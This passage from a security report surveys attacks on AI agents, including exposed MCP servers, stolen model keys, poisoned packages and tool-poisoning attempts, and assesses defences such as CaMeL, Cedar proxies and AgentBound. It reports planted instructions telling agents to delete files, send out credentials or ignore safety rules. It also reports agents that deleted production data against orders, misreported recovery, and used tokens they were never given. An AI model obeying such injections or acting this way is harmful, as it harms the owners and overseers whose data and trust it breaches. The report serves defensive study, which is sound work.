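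The most relevant product for agents that use several providers is n8n, which connects agents to other services and stores the credentials for them. It accounts for 113,926 of the addresses. Among the n8n servers whose version was visible, 76.1% ran a release with at least one known vulnerability scored 9.0 or higher. An attacker who takes over one of these servers may get keys to every service in its workflows.

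Censys found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). Roughly 90 advertised a tool that runs commands.

A reachable server may still require a login, and some of the addresses may be other researchers' decoys. Scans also miss the exposure that matters most for prompt injection, which is whether outsiders can send text to the agent. The hypothetical support agent could run on a machine with no public address and never appear in Censys's data, even though any stranger can send it a ticket.

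### What attackers try on decoys

AWS runs tens of thousands of decoy servers in a network called MadPot. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against all other technologies rose by about 80%, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Half of new AI decoys received their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier.

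These figures show that an exposed AI server will soon attract attackers. The number of attackers may not have grown ninefold, because one program that tries the same exploit on every address can add thousands of attempts. The totals also depend on how many decoys imitate AI software. The decoys have no customers or real data, so none of the 6.2 million attempts on them harmed anyone.

The measured share of attacks aimed at MCP depends heavily on the method. Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic consisted of probes for MCP servers, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. In July, the research group XLab studied NadMesh, a network of hijacked machines whose controller lists MCP as its first target. The Hacker News reports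 that MCP made up 0.78% of the exploit traffic XLab observed from NadMesh, while more than half went to Docker and Jenkins, two older tools for running and building software. Neither percentage applies to attacks in general, because Pillar's decoys attracted attackers looking for AI systems and XLab's figure covers a single botnet.

Many recorded sessions are probes rather than break-in attempts. The security company GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 sessions on its AI decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses sent tens of thousands of requests, including questions such as how many states the US has, to learn which model would answer (TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*).

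One AWS decoy imitated an MCP server with a tool that hands out cloud credentials. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that an intruder called this tool 348 milliseconds after reading its description, tested the fake credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. The server gave credentials to any caller, so the intruder didn't need to hijack a model.

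### Attackers' own records

In October and November 2026, Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign in which attackers used Artex, an open-source program whose AI agents test a system's security. Some of the decoys imitated services that provide access to language models, and the agents' requests to them included notes on earlier operations.

The notes listed hundreds of targets, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The agents checked each stolen key and pooled the working ones to pay for more model use, which let them search for more keys. Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target. The notes may also be unreliable because language models wrote them, and a model may record a success that never happened.

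Figures from human criminals can be just as doubtful. The count of 3,811 unique AWS keys comes from the NadMesh operator's control panel, which also showed 17,700 installations in total but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours.

Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed Artex control panels, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. An FBI alert from 13 November gives a figure of more than 1,600 (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). The number of criminal users could be lower, because some panels may belong to legitimate testers, or higher, because careful attackers would hide theirs.

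### The market for stolen access

Google Threat Intelligence Group found an exposed server with a dashboard for sorting and testing more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 8 September, and Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the find. This is stronger evidence of harm than a key in a public file, because attackers had already collected these secrets for use. The total doesn't show how many secrets still worked or how many companies they came from.

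Demand for such access appears to be growing. Google saw more buyers and more sellers of AI accounts in 2026, and the average advertised price more than doubled, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The price rise could mean that demand grew faster than supply, or that sellers began to offer more expensive subscriptions. Buyers also don't always pay the advertised price.

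Pillar found a marketplace that sold unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Sellers can profit at that discount because the victims pay for the usage. METR, an AI research organisation, estimated that a thief used one of its keys to spend about $600,000 in model credits in roughly three weeks.

This market gives criminals a reason to attack even agents that have no valuable data. A public chatbot that can read only the help pages still has a model key worth stealing, though the company running it may consider it low-risk.

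### Injection attempts outside the laboratory

The attackers in these counts mostly exploited exposed software or used stolen keys. There is less evidence about criminals who plant instructions for other people's agents. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to do this. That is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

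AWS recorded an attempt at tool poisoning that same month, in which an intruder prepared false tool definitions on a decoy MCP server. The definitions contained instructions for any connected agent to send credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore its safety rules. Computertrends reports that the intruder never registered the definitions and later deleted the files, and that no agent loaded them. The sample ransomware included the key for recovering the data. AWS therefore thinks the intruder was probably testing the technique.

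Counting hostile instructions on live web pages would not show how much harm they do either, because a search can find the text but can't show whether any agent acted on it.

| Finding | What it establishes | Harm to a victim |
|---|---|---|
| 24,008 secrets in public MCP files | Leaks, with 2,117 working keys | Unknown |
| 267,915 addresses with AI software | Exposure to the internet | Unknown |
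| 6.2 million exploit attempts in a quarter | Attacks on decoys | None on the decoys |
| Hundreds of targets in Artex agents' notes | Attackers' interest and claimed results | Amazon could not confirm every case |
| 23,800 secrets on an attacker's server | Collection of secrets by attackers | Theft; later use unknown |
| False tool definitions on a decoy | One attempt at tool poisoning | None |

### Company surveys and missing figures

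Surveys can cover systems that scans and decoys don't reach, because employees know about software inside their own company. In the SANS Institute's 2026 identity survey, 76% of respondents reported sharp growth in non-human identities. Their answers reflect what they believe about their companies, and they can't include accounts they have never heard of. Researchers who count exposed servers or leaked keys directly often don't know who owns them or what they can do.

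GitGuardian's customer data avoids some of these problems, because software tracked the secrets inside customers' systems. Of the issues it flagged, 60.4% were secrets still in use long after they were due for replacement. But this is a share of issues, not of companies, and it covers only organisations that chose to buy the product.

None of these studies measures how many injection attempts reach working agents, or what share of deployed agents can change data in two or more clouds. Skverer tried to separate tools that only read data from those that write it, but the language model couldn't do this reliably from README files, and he left the question to future research that examines the code. Examining the code would not be enough for a deployed agent, whose permissions also depend on the credentials its owner gives it.

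Separate figures from the cloud providers would not fill this gap. Suppose AWS and Google Cloud each surveyed the same group of agents, and found that a share a could write in AWS and a share b in Google Cloud. The share that could write in both would lie anywhere between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

If the shares were 60% and 50%, the overlap could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Narrowing that range would require matching each agent's identity in one cloud with its identity in the other, and usually only the company that runs the agent has the records to do that.

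## Incidents involving stolen tokens, poisoned packages and agent error

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on customers' websites. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts through OAuth grants, and Salesloft kept the tokens in its own AWS environment. In August 2025, attackers stole those tokens and used them to copy customers' Salesforce data. The theft is one of the best-documented cases of an attack that crossed from one company's cloud into others.

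### Salesloft Drift, from one GitHub account to many companies

The intrusion began months before the theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They later got into Drift's AWS environment, where they found the tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that Salesloft did not say how they got into the GitHub account.

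*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the theft from Salesforce lasted from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thieves counted the records in each customer's account, then exported large volumes of them, including support cases and user details. They then searched the copies for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, concluded that the thieves' main purpose was to collect such credentials. The report does not describe any login to a customer's AWS or Snowflake account with credentials found this way.

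Each step relied on a trust decision that somebody had made earlier.

| Trust decision | What it gave the thieves |
|---|---|
| Salesloft stored secrets for deploying software in GitHub | A way from GitHub into AWS |
| Customers let Salesloft hold tokens for their Salesforce accounts | A way from Salesloft's AWS environment into customers' data |
| Salesforce accepted the tokens from whoever presented them | Access that looked like Drift's own |
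| Customers' staff wrote keys and passwords into Salesforce records | Possible access to further clouds |

The thieves used Drift's tokens without going through its model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved application in Salesforce, when they had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud.

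On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August, although Salesloft had at first indicated that the campaign affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen.

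Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft held the tokens for all of them in one place, so the thieves didn't need to attack each organisation separately.

### Packages that turned developers' agents into search tools

Developers who install software also trust the people who maintain it. In July 2025, an attacker added instructions to an official release of the Amazon Q extension, which puts AWS's coding assistant into a developer's editor. The instructions told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS traced the change to an overly permissive GitHub token in its build configuration. It said that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that no customer lost anything.

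The extension delivered the attacker's injection to every user who updated, so the attacker didn't have to wait for an agent to come across it. If the code had run, the damage would have depended on the cloud credentials each developer had on their machine.

A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, in an attack known as s1ngularity. The malware looked for AI command-line tools on each developer's machine and told them to search the files for secrets. GitGuardian counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. Using the AI tools meant the attackers didn't have to write a search program that anticipated every place a developer might keep a key. The tools gave the malware no new access, because it already ran with the developer's permissions.

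Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025, stole developers' credentials for GitHub and the package registry npm, then used them to add itself to the packages those developers maintained. Each infected package could therefore lead to more stolen credentials and more infected packages. On 11 May 2026, a version called "Mini Shai-Hulud" put malicious releases into more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, the main registry for Python, according to LiteLLM (2026). One of the PyPI packages was the official package of the AI company Mistral.

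LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to many model providers, including Mistral. This attack did not affect it because its software contacted Mistral's service directly and never installed the Mistral package that contained the malware.

Attackers have also adapted the method to agents. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found harmful "skills" for the self-hosted agent OpenClaw. The skills posed as ordinary automation packages but contained backdoors and programs that steal information, Help Net Security reports. VirusTotal now scans every skill in OpenClaw's public marketplace, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

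### TeamPCP and the first LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, compromised several companies' development tools. It compromised Aqua Security's Trivy security scanner on 19 March, tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, and LiteLLM on 24 March (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026).

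The Trivy attack was possible because Aqua had not fully recovered from an earlier one. After disclosing that attack on 1 March, Aqua replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once. Aqua said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as they were issued.

A company that has to revoke an agent's access at several providers can expose its new credentials if it works in the wrong order. Suppose an intruder holds two credentials, and the first opens the store where the company keeps its secrets. If the company replaces the second credential before it revokes the first, the intruder can read the replacement. The company has to revoke every old credential that can reach the store before it puts new ones there, even if this interrupts the agent's work.

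LiteLLM was a valuable target because applications that use it to reach several model providers must give it a key for each. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. They searched machines for passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials for AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, so one infected machine could expose its owner's accounts with all three providers.

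LiteLLM believed the attack came through Trivy, a scanner it used to check its code. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) says LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the compromised scanner, which led to malicious code in the packages. But LiteLLM's early findings suggested the attackers bypassed its normal release process and uploaded the packages directly, perhaps with a maintainer's stolen account. Both versions could be true if the scanner leaked the credentials the attackers used for the upload.

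Users could receive the malicious versions without choosing to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers often depend on it. If those packages didn't specify a version, the installer fetched the latest. The official container image was safe because LiteLLM had pinned its dependencies to fixed versions. But pinning also delays good updates, as it did for some users of Gemini CLI, so a company that pins its tools needs someone to follow security notices.

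The number of victims is uncertain. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, but calls these figures reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. They are better read as the number that could have received the malware than as a count of thefts. The evidence that some thefts led to further crimes is firmer. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP stole AWS keys and GitHub tokens from build environments and made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant responded to numerous incidents connected with the campaign.

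### Was AI the target?

Trend Micro concluded that the March campaign did not specifically target AI systems, and that LiteLLM was affected because of the tools its developers used. The order of events supports this account, since the attackers had already compromised Trivy when they reached LiteLLM. CloudSEK expects AI infrastructure to be a prime target in future.

The group's interest in AI is clearer in its later work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the group's malware plants or alters files in the hidden folders that coding assistants use, where developers are unlikely to notice them. The group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

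Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found TeamPCP had used prompt injection against security scanners built on language models and against coding assistants. This is better evidence of criminal use than the tool definitions that an intruder prepared on AWS's decoy and then deleted, because it comes from investigations of real break-ins. But it doesn't show how often the injections worked, or whether the group needed them to steal anything.

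Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026 as alleged members of TeamPCP (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 organisations were compromised worldwide and that the men face 14 charges between them. The group's methods had already spread by August, because the source code for a third version of Shai-Hulud had been online since May.

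### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security checks, and began signing its container images so that users could verify where they came from. On 21 October 2026, that pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The malware stole credentials and loaded tools for running an attacker's commands. It also reached the container images, which had been safe in March.

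*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen OAuth tokens for GitHub's command-line tool both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. Approval rules are meant to ensure that someone other than the author reviews a change. GitHub can check only which account a token belongs to, so attackers with stolen tokens can satisfy the rule without a second person looking at the code.

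The signature was also valid, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had produced the package. In March, a signature check could have exposed the packages uploaded from outside the pipeline, if users had run one, but the October package would have passed the same check and seemed safe. LiteLLM said the attacker had to get past several independent controls. It has since replaced its signing key and stopped using a stored key for new releases. That makes the key harder to steal, but a compromised pipeline could still sign a harmful package.

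### METR's exposed dashboard

A key stolen from METR, an AI research organisation, was worth about $600,000 to a thief. METR (2026) traces the theft to a dashboard that one of its researchers built in March 2026 to manage agents running on a personal AWS machine. An AI model had written much of the code. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently switched the login off, and anyone on the internet could use the dashboard for several days.

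METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the dashboard, the attacker asked an agent for its model provider's key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also installed a login key to keep access to the machine, and used the provider's key for about three weeks to run publicly available models. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not pay the $600,000 that the usage would have cost.

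Three conditions let the theft continue for so long. METR's ordinary experiments use huge amounts of model time, so heavy usage did not stand out. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding its limits. The key also had no spending limit, and METR says the provider did not offer one for that type of key at the time.

The prompt was the most striking step but perhaps the least important, because someone who could log in to the machine might have found the key without asking the agent. If the login system had denied everyone access when it failed, it would have stopped the attacker at the start. A spending limit would have reduced the loss.

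The researcher had no access to METR's confidential data, and METR found that the thief got nothing beyond the one key. METR had a closer call in May, when attackers using agents to look for weaknesses probed its public systems. At the time, one of those systems had a bug that could expose a database of unpublished test results, where METR had accidentally put results from non-public models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same system in passing, but METR saw no sign that they found the bug.

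### Harm without an attacker

The same permissions that a thief could exploit can also let an agent destroy data by mistake. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes. It then told him incorrectly that he couldn't restore the data.

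The agent could do this damage because it had permission to change the production database, which held the real records. Lemkin had told it in the conversation to change nothing, but the database checked only the agent's credentials. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases. With that separation, an agent that ignores such an order while working on the development copy can damage only the copy.

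Jer Crane, the founder of car-rental software company PocketOS, said that in April 2026 a coding agent ran into a credential problem during routine work in a test environment and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The agent sent the deletion request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the backups were stored with it. Railway later recovered the data.

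Somebody had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of storage. This is ambient authority of the kind Hardy described, and nobody had even meant the agent to have the token. If the token had been limited to domains, the agent's deletion request would have failed with an error. Separate backups would have let the company recover without Railway's help, though they wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

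Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. According to Help Net Security, the agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. It evidently had permission to make paid calls with no effective limit on their number or total price. At roughly $3.30 a call and four calls a second, a $1,000 limit would have stopped it in just over a minute.

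The thief who took METR's key used about

$600,000 / (21 × 24 hours) ≈ $1,200 an hour

so the accounting agent cost its owner money about 40 times as fast. The thief had a reason to avoid notice, and the agent had none. That made the agent's mistake easier to detect, but also left much less time to react.

Agents under test at AI laboratories also reached outside organisations in 2026, in Anthropic's case after errors in the configuration of its evaluations.

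### The incidents sorted by cause

The table gives one main cause for each incident, from the point of view of the people who suffered or risked the loss.

| Incident | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen credential | Tokens for many customers in one place; keys in Salesforce records |
| Amazon Q extension | Poisoned component | Build token with excess permission; hostile prompt in the release |
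| Nx | Poisoned component | Local AI tools that could read the developer's files |
| Shai-Hulud | Poisoned component | Stolen developer accounts |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Poisoned component | Credentials probably stolen through Trivy; unpinned versions |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Poisoned component | Stolen GitHub tokens |
| METR | Broken login | Direct request to the agent; key without a spending limit |
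| Replit | Excess permission | Agent ignored an instruction |
| PocketOS | Excess permission | Token left in a file; backups stored with the data |
| Accounting agent | Excess permission | Loop in the agent's behaviour |

Poisoned components account for five of the ten incidents, but the count depends on which victim's point of view is used. For a company that installed LiteLLM in October, the cause was a poisoned package, while for LiteLLM itself it was the theft of its GitHub tokens. Attackers can use stolen tokens to publish poisoned packages, which can then steal more tokens, as in Shai-Hulud, the clearest example. A company that protects its publishing credentials therefore also protects the people who install its software.

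METR's case fits none of the four usual causes. The attacker did instruct the agent, but the dashboard treated the attacker as a legitimate user, so the agent had no outside text to mistake for its owner's. The attacker got the key only by breaking in, then used it to spend the credits.

None of the ten incidents began with indirect prompt injection, the weakness behind EchoLeak and most other attacks researchers have demonstrated on assistants. The hostile prompts in the Amazon Q and Nx cases arrived with malicious code, after the attackers had got past the important defences. In these incidents, at least, criminals used methods that also work against companies with no agents. The agents added credentials worth stealing and, in the Nx case, a quick way to search for them.

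### Which incidents become public

These ten cases are not a random sample, because some kinds of incident are easier to notice than others. A poisoned package sits in a public registry where anyone can examine it. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the first alarm about LiteLLM after the malware disrupted his machine. When an agent deletes a database, the database's owner notices at once. But a successful injection can look like normal work to the user and in the providers' logs.

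Companies also choose what to disclose. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the Salesloft Drift incident, but only 22, about 3%, had confirmed an impact by September 2025. Some of the others may have found that they lost nothing, and some may have told only their own customers. The Replit and PocketOS cases became widely known because the people affected wrote about them, and METR published its account voluntarily. The public can't identify the company whose accounting agent Mandiant described.

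The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* criticises the three companies for paying researchers who found flaws in their agents but not publicising the flaws. Customers who don't know about a flaw have little reason to search old logs for signs that someone exploited it.

Other incentives inflate the numbers. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the March attacks, and extortionists benefit from being feared. Security companies benefit from large estimates, although CloudSEK disclosed the limits of its own.

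A simple calculation shows how far unequal reporting could distort the picture. Suppose that ten companies lose data through poisoned packages and another ten through injections, and that half of the package thefts become public but only one in 50 of the injections. The public would then hear of about five package thefts. The chance of hearing about no injections at all would be

0.98^10 ≈ 82%

The reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a list with no thefts by injection could mean either that such thefts are rare or that they are common and companies seldom notice them.

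## Access controls outside the model

A company can limit what a prompt injection does without knowing how often injections succeed. Hard limits outside the model can lock the agent's plan, check each tool call or determine whose permissions apply. But researchers have tested most of these controls much less than the filters and models trained to resist injection that Nasr and colleagues broke.

### CaMeL and the plan a ticket cannot change

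*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two models. One model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other has no tools and turns untrusted text into values, such as the type of problem a customer has. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

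Suppose the support agent's owner tells it to read each new ticket, look up the sender's account, find the error in the logs and reply. The first model writes these steps as a program without seeing the ticket. If the ticket contains instructions to query the data warehouse and email the result to a stranger, they may fool the second model, but that model can't query the warehouse, and the program has no step that does.

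An attacker can still try to change the values the program uses, so the interpreter gives each value labels that record where it came from and who may read it. When the program combines values a and b, the new value's labels are

readers = R(a) ∩ R(b)

sources = S(a) ∪ S(b)

The interpreter compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. For example, the policy for email could require every recipient to be on the message's list of permitted readers. If only a customer and the company's staff may read that customer's record, the agent could not email it to anyone else.

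The same labels can block legitimate work. If the agent's reply to a customer quotes an internal log that only staff may read, the reply gets the same staff-only label and the agent can't send it. Someone has to write a rule for which parts of a log the agent may release.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It is least suited to tasks where the next step depends on the text the agent reads. When a customer writes "please send the export again", the agent can resend it only if the program already includes that option.

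AgentDojo's attacks are old, but their age matters less for the interpreter than for a filter, because the interpreter doesn't need to recognise hostile wording. But its guarantee covers only what the policies express, so a hostile ticket can still make the second model summarise the problem falsely. The program can also leak a secret through a side channel, for example by fetching a web page a number of times that depends on the secret. The attack on Claude Code through Hugging Face's download counters used a similar channel.

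### Rules for each tool call

CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent around the interpreter. A company can instead keep its agent and check each tool call before it runs. Cedar is a language for writing such checks. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action on a resource under stated conditions. For example, a rule might let the support agent read a customer record only if the record belongs to the ticket's verified sender.

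*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that enforces Cedar access rules between an agent and the services it uses. The person responsible for the data defines the widest access any agent may have, and the agent's builder can only narrow it. The proxy holds the services' credentials, so the agent never needs them. The proxy can reject a call, narrow a query before it reaches the database, or remove fields from the answer before the model reads it.

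The evaluation consisted of 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, which companies use for support requests. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if a protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the proxy reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. When each group of related tasks counted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

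In 20 of the tasks, the attacks adapted to the agent's responses, which is a harder test than a fixed set of texts. But the threat model excludes attackers who work out the rules by probing them, and the tests left out human approval and limits on what an agent does over time. The researchers work for the data company Redpanda, and their prototype is a simplified version of the company's production system.

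The proxy reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share they fulfilled safely rose by 21.8 points in the weighted analysis, because many agents without the proxy had exposed protected data while fulfilling requests.

In four answers, the model reconstructed a protected value that it had never read. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed information about the hidden ones. Suppose an agent can't see salaries but can ask how many employees earn more than a given amount. If an employee's salary is one of 1,024 possible values, ten well-chosen questions are enough to find it:

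log₂ 1,024 = 10

One commercial version of these checks is Policy, which AWS announced in *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025). It blocks unauthorised actions from outside the agent's code. A newer AWS service, Greenlight, helps companies write the rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts the rules from materials such as security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to look for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.

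Such a proof can show what the rules allow, but not whether the company should allow it. If the records include an unnoticed attack, the model might draft a rule that permits it, and the people who approve the draft would have to catch the mistake.

### Manifests for MCP servers

Checks on tool calls don't control what an MCP server's own code does. A server on a developer's machine often runs with the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious server could read the developer's SSH keys while answering a harmless request.

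*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts the permission system that Android uses for phone apps. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists what it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves the exact folders and addresses, and the server runs in a container that blocks everything else. The container adds a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and less than one millisecond to each operation.

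A language model can write the manifest from the server's source code. The researchers sent manifests for 96 popular servers to the people who maintain them and report that 80.9% were correct. However, 74% of the requests got no reply. The published percentages imply that 17 maintainers accepted their manifest and four rejected it, with four more cases undecided, so the result rests on 21 verdicts:

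17 / (17 + 4) ≈ 81%

Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The model's manifests were identical to theirs for 28 servers. For the other 20, the model made 29 errors, 23 of which left out a permission. A missing permission can stop a server from working, but it doesn't expose data.

The researchers tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks on eight servers, failed on five, and stopped only some of the attacks on the last, which combined several. It blocked a maps server that secretly contacted a different address. It could not block a server for telling the time whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The model made those transfers with a permitted tool on another server, so only the recipient was wrong.

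The test did not include attacks adapted to evade AgentBound. It also favoured the defence because the four servers in the first collection ran with manifests made for the original, harmless versions. The publisher of a malicious server can also write its manifest and request more access than the server needs, and the user would then have to notice this and refuse.

### Policies for chains of tools

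A manifest restricts one server, and many rules for tool calls apply to one call at a time. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar et al., 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications that confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which appeared only when an agent used several tools.

Their own design gives every tool and every piece of data a sensitivity level, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted. A session takes the level of the most sensitive data it has touched and never returns to a lower one:

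C(session) ← max(C(session), C(data))

If the agent tries to send data out against the policy, the software blocks the call and ends the session. Under such a policy, a support agent couldn't file a public bug report after reading a confidential customer record. But it also couldn't email the customer about her own account, because the data's sensitivity level doesn't show whose data it is. CaMeL can allow the email and still block the bug report because it keeps a list of who may read the data.

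Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft checked every combination of 16 policies covering 32 tools. The stricter of two modes lets tools work together only if they have the same level, and it blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. The looser mode allows mixed levels as long as nothing above Public leaves the company, and it blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three.

These percentages don't measure protection against attackers. They depend on how the researchers distributed the policies among the levels. In the looser mode, the 12 policies that keep data inside the company combine freely with one another, which gives 66 permitted pairs, and the three public policies give three more. The email policy combines with none of the others. The share of permitted pairs is therefore

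(66 + 3) / 120 = 57.5%

Under these policies, no agent could both read a customer database and answer by email. The researchers demonstrated how to track live sessions with three worked examples, but they reported no tests against attacks, adaptive or otherwise.

When a policy blocks useful work, one suggestion is to divide the job into shorter chains. This is safe only if the sensitivity level passes from one chain to the next. A new session starts at Public unless someone specifies otherwise, so confidential notes from the first chain could enter the second without a label.

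### Passing a user's identity through the agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a check on a tool call should trace both the text that led to the call and the authority behind it, from a person through the agent to the tool. CaMeL's labels provide the history of the text. Companies can trace authority with token exchange, a standard that lets software trade one token for another. The new token can name both the person the software serves (the subject) and the software itself (the actor).

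Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a figure from the data warehouse.

1. She signs in to her company's identity provider, the service that manages employees' logins, and the agent's software receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The software sends the statement back to the identity provider, with the analyst as the subject, and asks for access to the warehouse. It can add proof of the agent's identity as the actor.
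3. The identity provider checks whether the company lets this agent use the warehouse for her. If so, it issues a signed grant addressed to the warehouse's authorization server.
4. That server accepts the grant and issues an access token.
5. The warehouse applies the analyst's permissions, and its log can name both her and the agent.

This exchange follows the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a draft internet standard. According to Ganesan, identity providers have already adopted ID-JAG for agents, and MCP uses it where a company manages access centrally. Ganesan proposes adding proof of the agent's identity as the actor. ID-JAG starts from a user's login, so it doesn't help with a ticket from a customer who has no account with the company's identity provider.

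The access token may still be a bearer token. The DPoP standard ties the token to a private key, which the agent must prove it holds whenever it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Storing the key in secure hardware prevents the thief from copying the key too, but malware on the agent's machine may still be able to request signatures.

AWS described its version of on-behalf-of access in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*. In the demonstration, sales and finance employees share an agent, and each employee's token includes their department. AgentCore checks the token before the agent runs and passes the information to downstream services. AWS's database returns only that department's records, and Salesforce applies its own rules for that employee. The filter for document collections is weaker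 because it runs in the application, so AWS recommends separate collections when a company needs strict isolation.

AWS concludes that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries." This is true of the boundary between sales and finance if the services are set up correctly. But as with any on-behalf-of access, a hostile document that a finance employee opens can still direct the agent to any record the employee is allowed to see.

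### Giving the agent its own identity

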